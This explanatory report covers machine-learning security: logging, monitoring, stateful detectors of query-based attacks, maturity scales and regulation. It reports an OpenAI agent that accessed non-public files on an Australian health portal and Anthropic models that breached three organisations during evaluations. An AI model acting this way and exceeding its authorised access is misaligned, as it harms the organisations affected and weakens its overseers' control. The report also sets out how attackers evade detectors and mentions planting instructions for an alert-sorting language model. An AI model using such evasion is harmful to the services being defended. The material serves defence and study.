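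Machine-learning systems differ from other software in that their model files can contain executable code. An employee who would never run a program from a stranger may load a stranger's model because it seems to be data. PyPI recommends that software projects refuse binary files from contributors because people cannot review them. A project that accepts models cannot follow this advice completely, since a person can't review billions of weights either. It can require the safetensors format, which at least rules out code that runs on loading.

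Machine-learning teams also often put research code into production. Pickle is convenient and fairly safe for a researcher who reloads files from their own computer, and an open Ray server does little harm in a closed laboratory. They become dangerous when a company loads strangers' pickle files or puts an open Ray server on the public internet. Hugging Face recalls in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) that the danger of pickle was acceptable when machine learning was young but not once people began to share models widely.

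Training clusters contain expensive processors, so an attacker can profit from a break-in without finding any valuable data. Cryptocurrency miners infect ordinary servers too, but a large cluster gives them far more computing power. They may also be harder to notice there than on an office server, because a training cluster is expected to be busy all night and its owners may mistake the mining for another experiment.

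## Missing logs and monitoring

The owners of a training cluster could tell a cryptocurrency miner from an experiment if they could look up who started the job. This requires a log, which is a file where a program records events as they happen, and a person or another program that reads it in time to act.

### What to record about each prediction

If the invoice service pays a forged invoice on 3 March and the accounts department doesn't discover it until June, the team may have replaced the model twice by then. The table lists what a useful record of each prediction contains.

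| Field | What the team cannot answer without it |
|---|---|
| Time | When did the attack begin, and what else happened that day? |
| Caller | Did the failed attempts before the payment come from one sender or from fifty? |
| Model and data version | Which model accepted the forgery, and what had it learned from? |
| Input, or its hash | What did the forgery look like, and has anyone sent it again? |
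| Output | What amount did the model read? |
| Confidence | Was the sender getting closer to the threshold? |
| Action taken | Did the program pay automatically, or did an employee approve the payment? |

The confidence scores can reveal an attack in progress. If one sender's photographs got fraud scores of 0.95, 0.91, 0.86 and 0.79, the sender was probably altering them to get below the threshold of 0.8. Without the scores, the log shows only three held payments and one that went through. The last field matters because the model may have been right. If the model gave the forgery a score of 0.9 and an employee approved the payment anyway, retraining the model will not prevent the same mistake.

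A version label is useful only if it identifies a single model. *An Exploratory Study of Dataset and Model Management* (Toma and Bezemer, 2024) found that most datasets and models in open-source applications were not properly integrated with version control, which programmers use to track changes. In such a project, the label "invoice-model" may refer to three different models over a year. Recording the hash of the model file avoids this confusion.

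Other companies may also need the information that logs record. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, consulted 12 specialists and designed a standard report for AI security incidents. The report includes the date or interval of the incident, the exact version of the model, and the point in the supply chain where the vulnerability arose, so that someone can warn others who use the same model. A company without logs would have to leave much of the report blank.

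The team must also choose between storing each input and storing only its hash. A SHA-256 hash takes only 32 bytes, but nobody can rebuild the photograph from it, so the team can't study the forgery or test a new model on it. Any change to a file changes its hash, so the team also can't use hashes to find photographs that are almost the same.

### Thousands of almost identical queries

Similarity between queries is often the only sign of an attack. An attacker who has no copy of a model can still find an adversarial example by trial and error, changing a picture slightly and using the model's output to choose the next change. If the service returns only a label, this can take tens of thousands of queries, according to Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*.

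Each photograph in such a series looks like an ordinary invoice, with a valid format and a plausible amount, so it passes the input checks and an employee who examined it would find nothing wrong. The pattern appears only when someone compares the sender's photographs and finds 14,000 versions of the same invoice sent from one account in a night.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that makes this comparison automatically. They call it stateful because it remembers earlier queries. A small neural network, the encoder E, first turns each new image x into a vector of 256 numbers. The detector then finds the k stored vectors from the same user that are closest to E(x) and averages their distances:

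d(x) = 1/k × Σ from j = 1 to k of ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖

Here x₁ to xₖ are the user's k most similar earlier queries. If d(x) is below a threshold, the detector flags the query, and the service can close the account immediately or after a random delay. The delay makes it harder for the attacker to learn which query was flagged.

The researchers set k to 50, so the detector does not flag a user for sending the same picture twice, but it also cannot flag anyone before their 51st query. They chose the threshold so that if someone submitted the whole training set in random order, the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of the images.

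The detector needs the encoder because distances between raw pixels are easy to manipulate. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Adding 0.05 to each, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a picture that looks only slightly brighter but is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8, away from the original. In one standard attack, neighbouring queries were about 0.03 apart. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to give similar vectors to a picture and its shifted, rotated or brightened copies, and distant vectors to different pictures.

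The detector's tests used small photographs of animals and vehicles. One known attack needed about 14,700 queries to produce an adversarial example and set off 288 alarms on average, or one every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible. Another attack needed about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks eventually succeeded, so the detector's benefit is that it makes attacks more expensive. If the service closes an account after each alarm, even the first attack uses up almost 300 accounts.

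The researchers then tried attacks that disguised the similarity between queries. The most effective set off 97 alarms and succeeded 76 per cent of the time. The researchers also calculated that if the service keeps each query for 100 hours, an attacker with a single account who could foresee every alarm would need more than a year, because the attacker would have to wait 97 times for the history to expire.

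Adversarial training is a poor substitute for a query history. The attack that had taken 14,700 queries took about 20,000 against an adversarially trained model, but still succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

The detector misses attacks developed elsewhere, such as the one Nasr's group developed on the public copy of Magika. Chen and colleagues recommend combining the detector with adversarial training to defend against such attacks. In their tests, adversarial training cut the success rate of one attack of this kind from 59 to 16 per cent, but raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent.

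Attacks that need few queries are also hard to catch. The winners of the phishing contest needed 320, so a detector that waits for 50 earlier queries could have flagged them at most six times. An attacker who will accept any mistake can send unrelated pictures until the model gets one wrong, which takes about 13 attempts if the model is 92 per cent accurate, as in this experiment.

### Attackers who know about the detector

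The 2019 detector keeps a separate history for each user, which is a weakness if accounts are cheap. An attacker who spreads 14,700 queries across 294 accounts, 50 to each, never sets off an alarm. An attacker whose accounts were caught one after another would need about as many, but the company would be warned.

Later detectors, such as Blacklight, compare each query with queries from all users. To save time, they compare short fingerprints of the images, but similar images do not always have similar fingerprints. Lee and colleagues have evaded Blacklight, as have other researchers.

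A looser definition of "similar" catches more disguised attacks but also flags more honest users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors. They note that designers usually set this trade-off by hand, choosing an encoder and threshold that work well in tests.

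False alarms are a particular problem where legitimate inputs resemble one another. A security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames, and a supplier may send 60 invoices on the same template. The 0.1 per cent rate that Chen's group used came from a varied collection of pictures, so it is little evidence of how often such customers would trigger false alarms.

Lee and colleagues try to distinguish an attacker's queries from a camera's frames by looking at the model's answers as well. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the model's confidence scores follow a pattern over time. They expect the scores for a camera's frames to be independent of one another. Their detector caught all the attack sequences in the main test with a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for an earlier detector.

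The assumption about cameras seems doubtful for footage of a slowly approaching car, since the score for "car" would probably rise steadily. Even at 6 per cent, a service with 5,000 honest customers would flag about 300 of them if each customer's queries count as one sequence. A company could use such a detector to decide whom to investigate, but should not close accounts automatically on that basis.

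### How much developers record

All these detectors need a history of queries, and studies of program code suggest that machine-learning developers mostly log other things. Foalem, Khomh and Li (2023), in *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 110 open-source projects. They found no logging statements at all in 24 of them. On average, the projects had one logging statement per 290 lines of code, compared with one per 30 lines in C and C++ programs and one per 51 in Java, according to earlier studies. (The abstract adds that Android apps log more than machine-learning projects, but the paper's own figures show the opposite, with one statement per 479 lines.)

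The group also sorted a sample of about 2,000 statements by stage of development. Training accounted for 36 per cent of them, and deployment, where outsiders send their queries, accounted for less than 4 per cent.

These shares can be misleading because a single logging statement in a deployed service may run a million times a day. Some of the projects may never have been deployed, and companies often record requests in separate server software that would not appear in a project's code. The study is better evidence of what machine-learning developers pay attention to than of what companies store.

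Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied 33 deep-learning projects and found that most logging statements were in the code that loads, trains and evaluates models. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 projects chosen for showing some concern for privacy, fairness, transparency or security. Of the 340 logging statements they classified, 73 per cent recorded no measurement of the model or its training, and most of the others recorded training settings, accuracy or weights. Only three of the projects used any of the security and safety libraries they looked for.

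A log line that recorded a caller and a time would count as containing no measurement, so the 73 per cent does not measure poor security logging. The group's survey helps to explain the gap, although only 22 people responded, 0.8 per cent of those invited. Asked whether their logs supported responsible AI, one respondent answered, "In no way, because the top-down commitment is missing." Another logged system events and data flow to fix performance problems and check for data leaks.

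Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2026) say in *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* that no study has systematically catalogued bad logging practice in machine-learning systems. Their paper describes how they plan to do this with 86,143 logging statements from 444 active projects, but it has no results.

A good log is of little use if the security team never sees it. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues called machine-learning environments "illegible" to security analysts, who had no operational insight into them. They had interviewed people at 28 organisations but did not report how many had this problem. Gupta and Galinkin suggested that year that the engineers who deploy a model often know little about it and watch whether the service is running and can handle the load. An attack of 14,000 queries would look normal to them because the service answers every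 query.

Siva Kumar's group recommends that developers identify the most important activities in their system, run known attacks on it and check that they can trace each attack in the log. The log should also feed into the program that the security team already uses to collect events from other computers. The invoice team could try this in an afternoon by sending 500 slight variations of one photograph from a test account and checking whether anyone notices.

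### Months between event and discovery

Two disclosures by AI companies in 2026 show how long it can take to discover an incident, even when a company's own model causes it. In June, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the main dates.

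| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency | 89 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 98 |

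OpenAI discovered the agent's actions 54 days later, while reviewing what it called "misaligned model activity". It evidently had some record of them, since the review could still find them, so the delay looks more like a failure of monitoring than of logging. Better monitoring would not have shortened the next 30 days, when OpenAI already knew, but a more detailed log might have helped if the company spent that time reconstructing events.

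Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the investigation to examine why government systems did not detect the breach of the portal. OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox, and the signals directorate heard of it five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well.

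OpenAI also said that its review "found no evidence of patient records being accessed". This finding is strong evidence if the log lists every file the agent opened, but it proves little if the log has gaps. It was also unclear at first how far the incident extended. TechRadar reported that three other government systems might have been affected, while officials quoted in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* said the agent had used only public information on three other sites, with authorisation.

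Anthropic's case took at least as long to become public. According to a July report by Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest event, although Anthropic may have discovered the problem earlier.

These two cases give a minimum for how long to keep logs. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, those of 18 June would have been gone more than three weeks before the review found the breach. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay before detection, and any such comparison leaves out events that nobody has discovered.

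### Storage, privacy and unread alerts

Most companies can store records for longer at little cost. At 3 megabytes each, the invoice service's 10,000 photographs a day take up about 11 terabytes a year. At the price Chen and colleagues used in 2019, 2.6 cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year of photographs would cost about $285 a month. The other fields take perhaps a kilobyte per photograph, or less than 4 gigabytes a year. The detector's history is also cheap to store. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would generate 5.5 gigabytes of vectors, which would cost 14 cents a month to keep.

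Privacy is a more serious problem with logging. Invoices contain names, addresses and bank details, and people may type far more personal things into a chatbot. Chen and colleagues warn against keeping users' queries longer than necessary, and their detector can work with the 256 numbers after the service has deleted the picture.

The stored vectors are not anonymous, however. The encoder gives similar pictures similar vectors, so anyone who obtains both the encoder and the vectors can check whether a particular photograph was submitted, and by which account. Hashes of short texts have the same problem. Someone can find the telephone number behind a hash by hashing every possible number and comparing the results. Hashing with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

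A reasonable compromise is to keep full inputs for a few months, with access limited to a few named people, and the other fields for at least a year, unless the law sets different limits. Keeping inputs for 90 days would have covered the 54 days in the Medicare case, but perhaps not the earliest of Anthropic's breaches.

Alerts take staff time to review. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the company's 100,000 daily attachments would raise about 100 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one employee more than eight hours, and the employee would probably soon stop reading them carefully. Grouping alerts by sender helps, because 288 alarms from one account then become a single case at the top of the list.

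Recording more events can make this worse. Foalem and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rodriguez, Khatoonabadi and Shihab had GPT-4o mini, a language model released in 2024, add logging statements to machine-learning programs. The model was moderately accurate at choosing the same places as human programmers, but it also added far too many statements elsewhere.

Finally, attackers can target the log itself. A thief who copies the invoice service's log gets the suppliers' bank details, along with the fraud scores that show how close each forgery came to succeeding. An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence. If the query history has a fixed length, an outsider can erase it without breaking in, by sending enough harmless queries to push out the old ones. Chen and colleagues estimated that flushing a history of 10,000 queries this way would raise the cost of one adversarial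 example from about $20 to $1,500 at Google's rates, which would deter a prankster but not someone forging a large invoice.

The usual protection against tampering is to copy each log entry immediately to a separate machine, where the model server can add entries but not change or delete them. Programmers should also keep passwords out of the log, because anyone who steals the log would get them too. If a company uses a language model to sort its alerts, an attacker can hide instructions for that model in a logged input, so the language model should be able to reorder alerts but not dismiss them.

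## How maturity is measured and what standards and laws require

Maturity models are scales of levels against which an organisation scores its practices. A manager with ten machine-learning teams can use the scores to compare the teams, or to see how one team has changed over a year, instead of reading every team's logs to find out which is careless. Official standards and laws cover many of the same practices, but they set out duties and recommendations instead of scores.

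### Twenty-eight tests and the lowest of four totals

Google's *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) scores a system on 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. One data test requires a schema, and one model test requires the team to know how much a model's predictions worsen as it ages. An infrastructure test requires quick rollback, and a monitoring test requires an alert when live inputs stop matching the schema.

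A team earns half a point for a test that someone runs by hand, provided that person documents the result and shares it. It earns a full point if a program runs the test repeatedly. Each group can therefore yield up to 7 points, and the final score is the lowest of the four totals:

score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

Suppose the attachment company earns 5 points for data, 4.5 for model development, 3 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring. It gets the 0.5 because an engineer checks the classifier's live accuracy by hand every quarter and circulates the result. Its overall score is the lowest of the four, 0.5. Breck and colleagues interpret the scores roughly as follows.

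| Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | More a research project than a product |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but possibly serious holes in reliability |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first attempt at the basics |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested, with room for more automation |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, fit for critical systems |
| Above 5 | Exceptional |

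Averaging the company's four totals would give a score of 3.25, placing it among systems fit for critical use. But the score is the lowest of the four totals, so more work on the model would not raise it. The company can reach 3 only by improving its monitoring, for example by automating the accuracy check and two more of the seven monitoring tests.

Breck and colleagues use the minimum of the four area scores because they consider all four areas important. They concede that this may discourage an engineer whose hard work on the data leaves the score unchanged. The minimum is a sensible choice for security because an attacker looks for the weakest part.

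However, none of the 28 tests mentions an attacker. Some still improve security, such as the one on rollback. But no test covers who supplied the training data, and the list deliberately leaves out ordinary software practice, so a team could earn all 28 points while loading pickle files from untrusted sources.

### One company on two scales

Microsoft's *Machine Learning operations maturity model*, the scale that Jönsson's group used for Swedish organisations, runs from level 0, where people do the work by hand, to level 4. Level 1 automates the building and testing of ordinary application code, and level 2 automates training. Level 3 automates releases, and the team can trace a deployed model back to its original data. At level 4, the team also collects detailed measurements from the deployed model, which can trigger retraining automatically.

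The attachment company would probably reach level 3, the second highest, if it trains and releases its classifier automatically and keeps every version. Microsoft's scale requires central measurements from the deployed model only at level 4, so the lack of monitoring lowers the company's rating by just one level, whereas it determines the company's entire result on the ML Test Score.

The table shows both scores now and after the company has automated three monitoring tests and its retraining.

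| Measure | Now | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's level (0 to 4) | 3 | 4 |
| ML Test Score (0 to 7) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Checks on who supplied the training data | None | None |

Both scores rise, but the company's classifier may have become easier to poison because it now retrains itself on unreported attachments. Microsoft designed the scale to grade automation, and it contains no security criteria. Because the scale is called a "maturity model", a customer could easily mistake "level 4" for a sign of security.

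### Scales written for security

*MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023) proposed the Machine Learning Security Maturity Model, a scale that does concern attackers. It takes its nine phases from the lifecycle that Amershi's group described at Microsoft. It attaches to these phases 19 security practices from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI and countermeasures kept by the research organisation MITRE. A company can reach one of three levels in each practice.

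One practice is "model hardening", which includes adversarial training. A company reaches level 1 if it hardens models occasionally, without a fixed procedure, level 2 if hardening is standard for every model, and level 3 if hardening is a planned part of training rather than a reaction to an event. Another practice is combining several models. A company reaches level 1 with a simple combination built without considering security, and level 2 only if it chose the combination to counter particular threats.

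These levels measure how consistently a company hardens its models, not how well the hardening works. For example, Magika was still vulnerable to larger changes after being trained against 10-byte ones. A company that trained every model this way by design would reach level 3 with the same weakness. Jedrzejewski and colleagues presented the scale as an early idea and left testing its validity with companies to future work. They advise companies to choose a target level for each practice rather than aim for the highest level in all of them.

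OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, released its AI Maturity Assessment in August 2025. It covers eight areas: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. According to SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI*, an assessor works through yes-or-no questions at three levels for each practice, and the company reaches a level only if every answer at that level and below is yes. A company that also meets some of the next level's criteria gets a plus sign.

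A company that meets all of level 1, most of level 2 and all of level 3 would therefore score 1+. Like Google's minimum, this rule stops advanced work from hiding a basic omission, but only within one practice. An average across all eight areas would bring the problem back, because good work on fairness or privacy could offset poor protection against poisoning. Anyone assessing security should look at the separate results.

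Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, organise security by role and stage instead of by level. They define eight roles, from a business stakeholder who sets policy to a specialist engineer who tests the system and leads the response to incidents. Each stage has its own threats and tasks. The team traces the origin of its data during planning, for instance, and tests the model against adversarial examples before deployment. A company can use this to find tasks that belong to nobody, which a level doesn't reveal. (The printed table of roles seems to swap the security knowledge of data scientists and data engineers, since the main text assigns adversarial machine learning to the scientists.)

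Zhang and colleagues list the lack of standard maturity models as one of the difficulties of running machine-learning systems. In *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared* (2026), the security company Cycode lists five independent models released between August 2025 and June 2026, so a company can choose the one that rates it highest. One, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has twelve categories and five levels. Another, from the training organisation SANS, has five stages.

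### The American guidance

Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) adapted a general framework for secure software to AI in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A). Most of them work at NIST, the US standards institute. They rank the defences by giving each task a high, medium or low priority.

Checking data for signs of poisoning before training has high priority. Including adversarial samples in the training and testing data has medium priority, which fits the evidence that adversarial training closes few of the gaps. Developers should log, analyse and validate all of a model's inputs and outputs, and clean or drop any that cause problems. They should test a model again whenever they retrain it or add a new data source. They should decide in advance when to return to an earlier version and when to stop using the model, and consider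 preparing to continue the work by other means.

Scanning models for malicious content has high priority, while the advice to consider safer file formats for models comes under a low-priority task. This ranking is harder to defend because scanners have a poor record on pickle files. A team with little time should change the format first.

Booth and colleagues also suggest checking that no model makes significant security decisions without a person involved. The attachment classifier makes 100,000 such decisions a day, so the company cannot have someone approve each one, but it could send doubtful files to an analyst.

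Following SP 800-218A is voluntary, and Booth and colleagues describe it as a starting point and "not a checklist". Each company selects the tasks that suit its risks and budget. A supplier that claims to follow the guidance may therefore have left out a task that matters to a customer, so the customer should ask which tasks the supplier selected. The guidance is written for generative AI and very large models, though its advice on data and testing would suit a small classifier just as well. It does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems.

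An executive order had required this work. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed the guidance as final in May 2026. The guidance supplements version 1.1 of the general framework. NIST published a draft of the next version, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026.

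### The UK code and the EU AI Act

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to the disposal of its data and models. Developers who train on public data, such as web pages, should record where and when they obtained it, so that they can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected them. Operators must log system and user actions. Developers must supply security updates where possible, and test a major update as thoroughly as a new model.

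The code is voluntary, so the word "must" in it applies only to companies that choose to follow it. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but a customer can now cite it in a contract.

The EU AI Act is binding, and its strictest technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Four of its articles relate to the gaps in development practice.

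Article 10 requires developers to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their datasets, look for gaps and biases, and make the data as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different rule. If somebody discovered in June that an invoice from March was forged, the March logs would still be available.

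For most systems, Article 12 of the Act describes the purpose of the logs but doesn't list the fields, so a company might decide to store no inputs. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must log the times of use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the results.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It requires measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. Adversarial training could be one such measure, but the article does not prescribe it. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later inputs, a loop similar to the one that turned undetected attachments into training data.

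| Subject | NIST SP 800-218A | UK code and ETSI standard | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Check for poisoning; verify origin where known | Record the source of public data | Manage origin, labelling and errors (Article 10) |
| Logging | Log and analyse all inputs and outputs | Log system and user actions | Record events automatically (12); keep logs for at least six months (19) |
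| Maintenance | Retest after retraining; plan for rollback | Supply updates; test major ones like new models | Maintain consistent performance (15) |
| Attacks on the model | Model threats; include adversarial samples | Assess threats; test before release | Counter poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate (15) |
| Force | Voluntary for companies | Voluntary | Binding, with postponed dates |

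The first high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Some guides, including Cycode's, still give the old date of August 2026.

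Even after 2027, these duties will not cover many of the systems that attackers target. The list of high-risk uses does not include attachment classifiers or programs that read invoices. Pressure to improve such systems has to come from customers, insurers or the company's own losses.

### Do high scores mean fewer incidents?

No study appears to have scored a group of companies on any of these scales and then checked which suffered more attacks. Breck and colleagues scored a number of Google's internal systems and found that the scores matched people's general impressions of them. This is weak support, since the same impressions may have guided the choice of tests. Microsoft claims that mature organisations are more likely to learn from incidents, but gives no data. Jedrzejewski's group planned to ask companies whether its scale was useful and easy to use, but the answers would not show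 whether it predicts attacks.

Counting incidents would also be misleading, because mature companies detect a larger share of them. For example, a company might suffer ten attacks in one year and detect two, then improve its defences and monitoring, and suffer six the next year and detect five. Its recorded incidents would rise from two to five, although the real number fell by 40 per cent. A fair study would need a measure that doesn't depend on the company's own logs, such as how often hired testers break in.

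Maturity scores also become outdated. OWASP's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) describes "maturity inflation" in companies whose programmers use AI to write code. If such a company produces ten times as much software as it did at its last assessment, its score may no longer describe how it works. The same could happen to a machine-learning team that has grown from three models to thirty since its last assessment.

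The scoring rules can produce odd results even when nobody cheats. A team that runs all 28 of Google's tests by hand and documents them earns half a point per test, or 3.5 points in each group of seven. Its final score of 3.5 falls in the band for "strong levels of automated testing and monitoring", although the team has automated none of the tests. Adopting certain tools can also raise a score. Breck and colleagues scored a hypothetical system that used TFX, Google's machine-learning platform, with its standard settings, and rated it "reasonably tested". They had not yet measured real systems built with TFX.

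A company can cheat on a self-assessment by answering yes. SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) has 15 questions and takes about ten minutes. To limit unsupported claims, its instructions cap any claim without documented evidence at stage 2 of 5. OWASP's assessment has a light version based on questions and a detailed version in which assessors look for proof, to get beyond what SecurityCareers.help calls "paper compliance".

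Requiring documents discourages false claims, but it also rewards paperwork. A team that checks its data carefully and writes nothing down would stay at stage 2, while a team with a thick policy that nobody follows might pass a careless assessor. The first team's low score is partly fair, because its good practice could disappear when one engineer leaves, but the second team's high score would be unjustified. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment*, from another security company, warns that reviews can turn into a "checkbox exercise" unless senior managers treat them as important.

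Cycode recommends backing every claim with a record that a named person can produce within one working day, and leaving the score blank otherwise. A log of what the company blocked last month, for example, would support a claim that it enforces its policy. Cycode sells software that generates such records, but the advice is sound because a log of blocked items is better evidence than a policy, though it shows only what the defence caught. The attachment company could go further by submitting 250 harmless, secretly marked files through ordinary accounts and counting how many reach the training data, a result that would be much harder to fake with a document.

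Cycode argues against self-reporting by citing survey figures showing that 90 per cent of organisations claimed to know where they used AI and 59 per cent confirmed or suspected unapproved use. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 49 per cent gave both answers. These answers conflict less than Cycode suggests, because a company that has found unapproved AI must have some ability to detect it.

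Scoring can be useful even if the score predicts nothing. When Breck and colleagues interviewed teams at Google, one team discovered a thousand lines of untested code that produced its model's inputs. Another realised that it had no way to notice if its worldwide service began to fail in a single country. The teams found these gaps by answering the questions, and would have benefited just as much without a score. This is a good reason to have an outsider ask the questions in an interview instead of sending the team a form.

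### A small firm that calls another company's model

Most of these scales suit organisations that train their own models. A firm of three people might sell a product that summarises contracts by sending them over the internet to a large AI company's model. The firm cannot make training reproducible or tune the model's settings. If it can do only three of Google's seven infrastructure tests and the other four count as zero, its score cannot exceed 3, however careful it is. It also could not get past level 1 on Microsoft's scale, because level 2 requires automated training. Zhang's framework has more roles than the firm has employees, so each person would need to take on several.

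The Cloud Security Alliance's model makes some allowance for this by having a company state whether it hosts a model itself, uses a hosted platform or only calls a finished service, according to *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*. But the scale grades a company's whole security programme. The alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* page says that it does not show whether a particular AI project is secure, which is almost the only question for a firm with a single product.

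A company's size is not a fair measure of its maturity. Cycode reports that SANS considers a thirty-person firm with documented stage 2 maturity better off than a large company that claims stage 3 without evidence.

A small firm's main risk is assuming that its supplier takes care of everything. Several Google teams interviewed by Breck and colleagues expected the larger service that supplied their data to detect any problem with it, or the engineers of the larger system that served their model to notice its failures. Breck's group argued that a small team may need different things from the data, and that its errors can be hidden by the noise of a larger system. Likewise, an AI company that serves millions of users is unlikely to notice that one customer's contract summaries have started to omit the penalty clauses.

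Booth and colleagues suggest a written agreement that states which party performs each task and how that party will show it has done so. A three-person firm may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but it can still use the list of tasks to see what those terms leave to the customer. It can also keep its own log and limit what its software does with the model's output. Whenever the supplier changes the model, the firm can test it on the same fifty contracts, comparing its summaries with known correct ones.

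The EU AI Act makes a similar division, and small firms can have more duties than they expect. If a firm uses another company's model to build a program that ranks job applicants, and sells the program under its own name, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027 it will have to meet the Act's requirements for that system, although it did not train the model and may never learn what data was used.

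## How maturity varies across organisations

Organisations can buy the same model and protect it very differently. Outsiders can seldom inspect their systems, so researchers who compare organisations mostly ask employees what their teams do. The answers suggest that organisations protect their models when they have seen or expect an attack, and that company size matters less. But the samples are small, and most of the answers are probably at least three years old.

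### Interviews at 28 organisations

For their 2020 review of the security development lifecycle (SDL), Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed the lead model developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. All 28 organisations said AI security mattered to their business, but only 3 said they secured their machine-learning systems. Another 22 said they did not, and 3 government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst, who was more worried about phishing emails and malware, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

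The paper's introduction says instead that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools. This is probably an error, because 25 is the number of organisations that answered, but it barely changes the share, which is 89 per cent rather than 88. The paper's counts by sector also add up to 29 organisations, not 28.

The sample should have favoured good results, because the researchers chose organisations that had already invested heavily in machine learning and included no start-ups. Of these organisations, 22 were in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, and most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. The result may still exaggerate the danger, since an organisation with good passwords and prompt updates could have answered "no" only for lack of a defence against adversarial examples.

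Only six organisations were willing to assign staff to the problem, and all six were large or governmental. Of the 28 organisations, 18 had more than 1,000 employees. If size made no difference, six organisations picked at random would all be among those 18 about one time in 20. This is modest evidence that large organisations are more willing to spend money, and it is weaker if one of the six was a small government body.

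Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would do the most harm. Ten respondents chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. Nobody chose flaws in software dependencies or a supply-chain attack, although attackers later used these routes against users of Ultralytics and LiteLLM. Respondents could name only one attack, so some may have worried about dependencies too.

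### Engineering practice by employer and team

A larger survey covers ordinary engineering practice, which many of the defences depend on. In *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020) collected 29 recommended practices from research papers and industry sources, then asked 313 practitioners whether their teams had adopted each one completely, mostly, partially or not at all. The table shows how some of the practices that affect security ranked among the 29, with 1 being the most widely adopted.

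| Practice | Rank |
|---|---|
| Keep versions of data, models, settings and training scripts | 3 |
| Control the labelling process strictly | 11 |
| Monitor deployed models continuously | 12 |
| Return automatically to an earlier model when needed | 13 |
| Check that input data are complete and balanced | 18 |
| Log predictions with the model version and input | 19 |
| Check all data from external sources | 22 |
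| Run automated regression tests, which check that a change has broken nothing | 27 |

The two most popular practices were choosing a training objective that is easy to measure and sharing it with the team. Both help a team to improve its model. Checking external data was much less common. Fewer than 10 per cent of respondents said their teams fully checked all of it, and about a third said their teams did not check it at all. Without these checks, a team may train its model on a public dataset that an attacker has poisoned.

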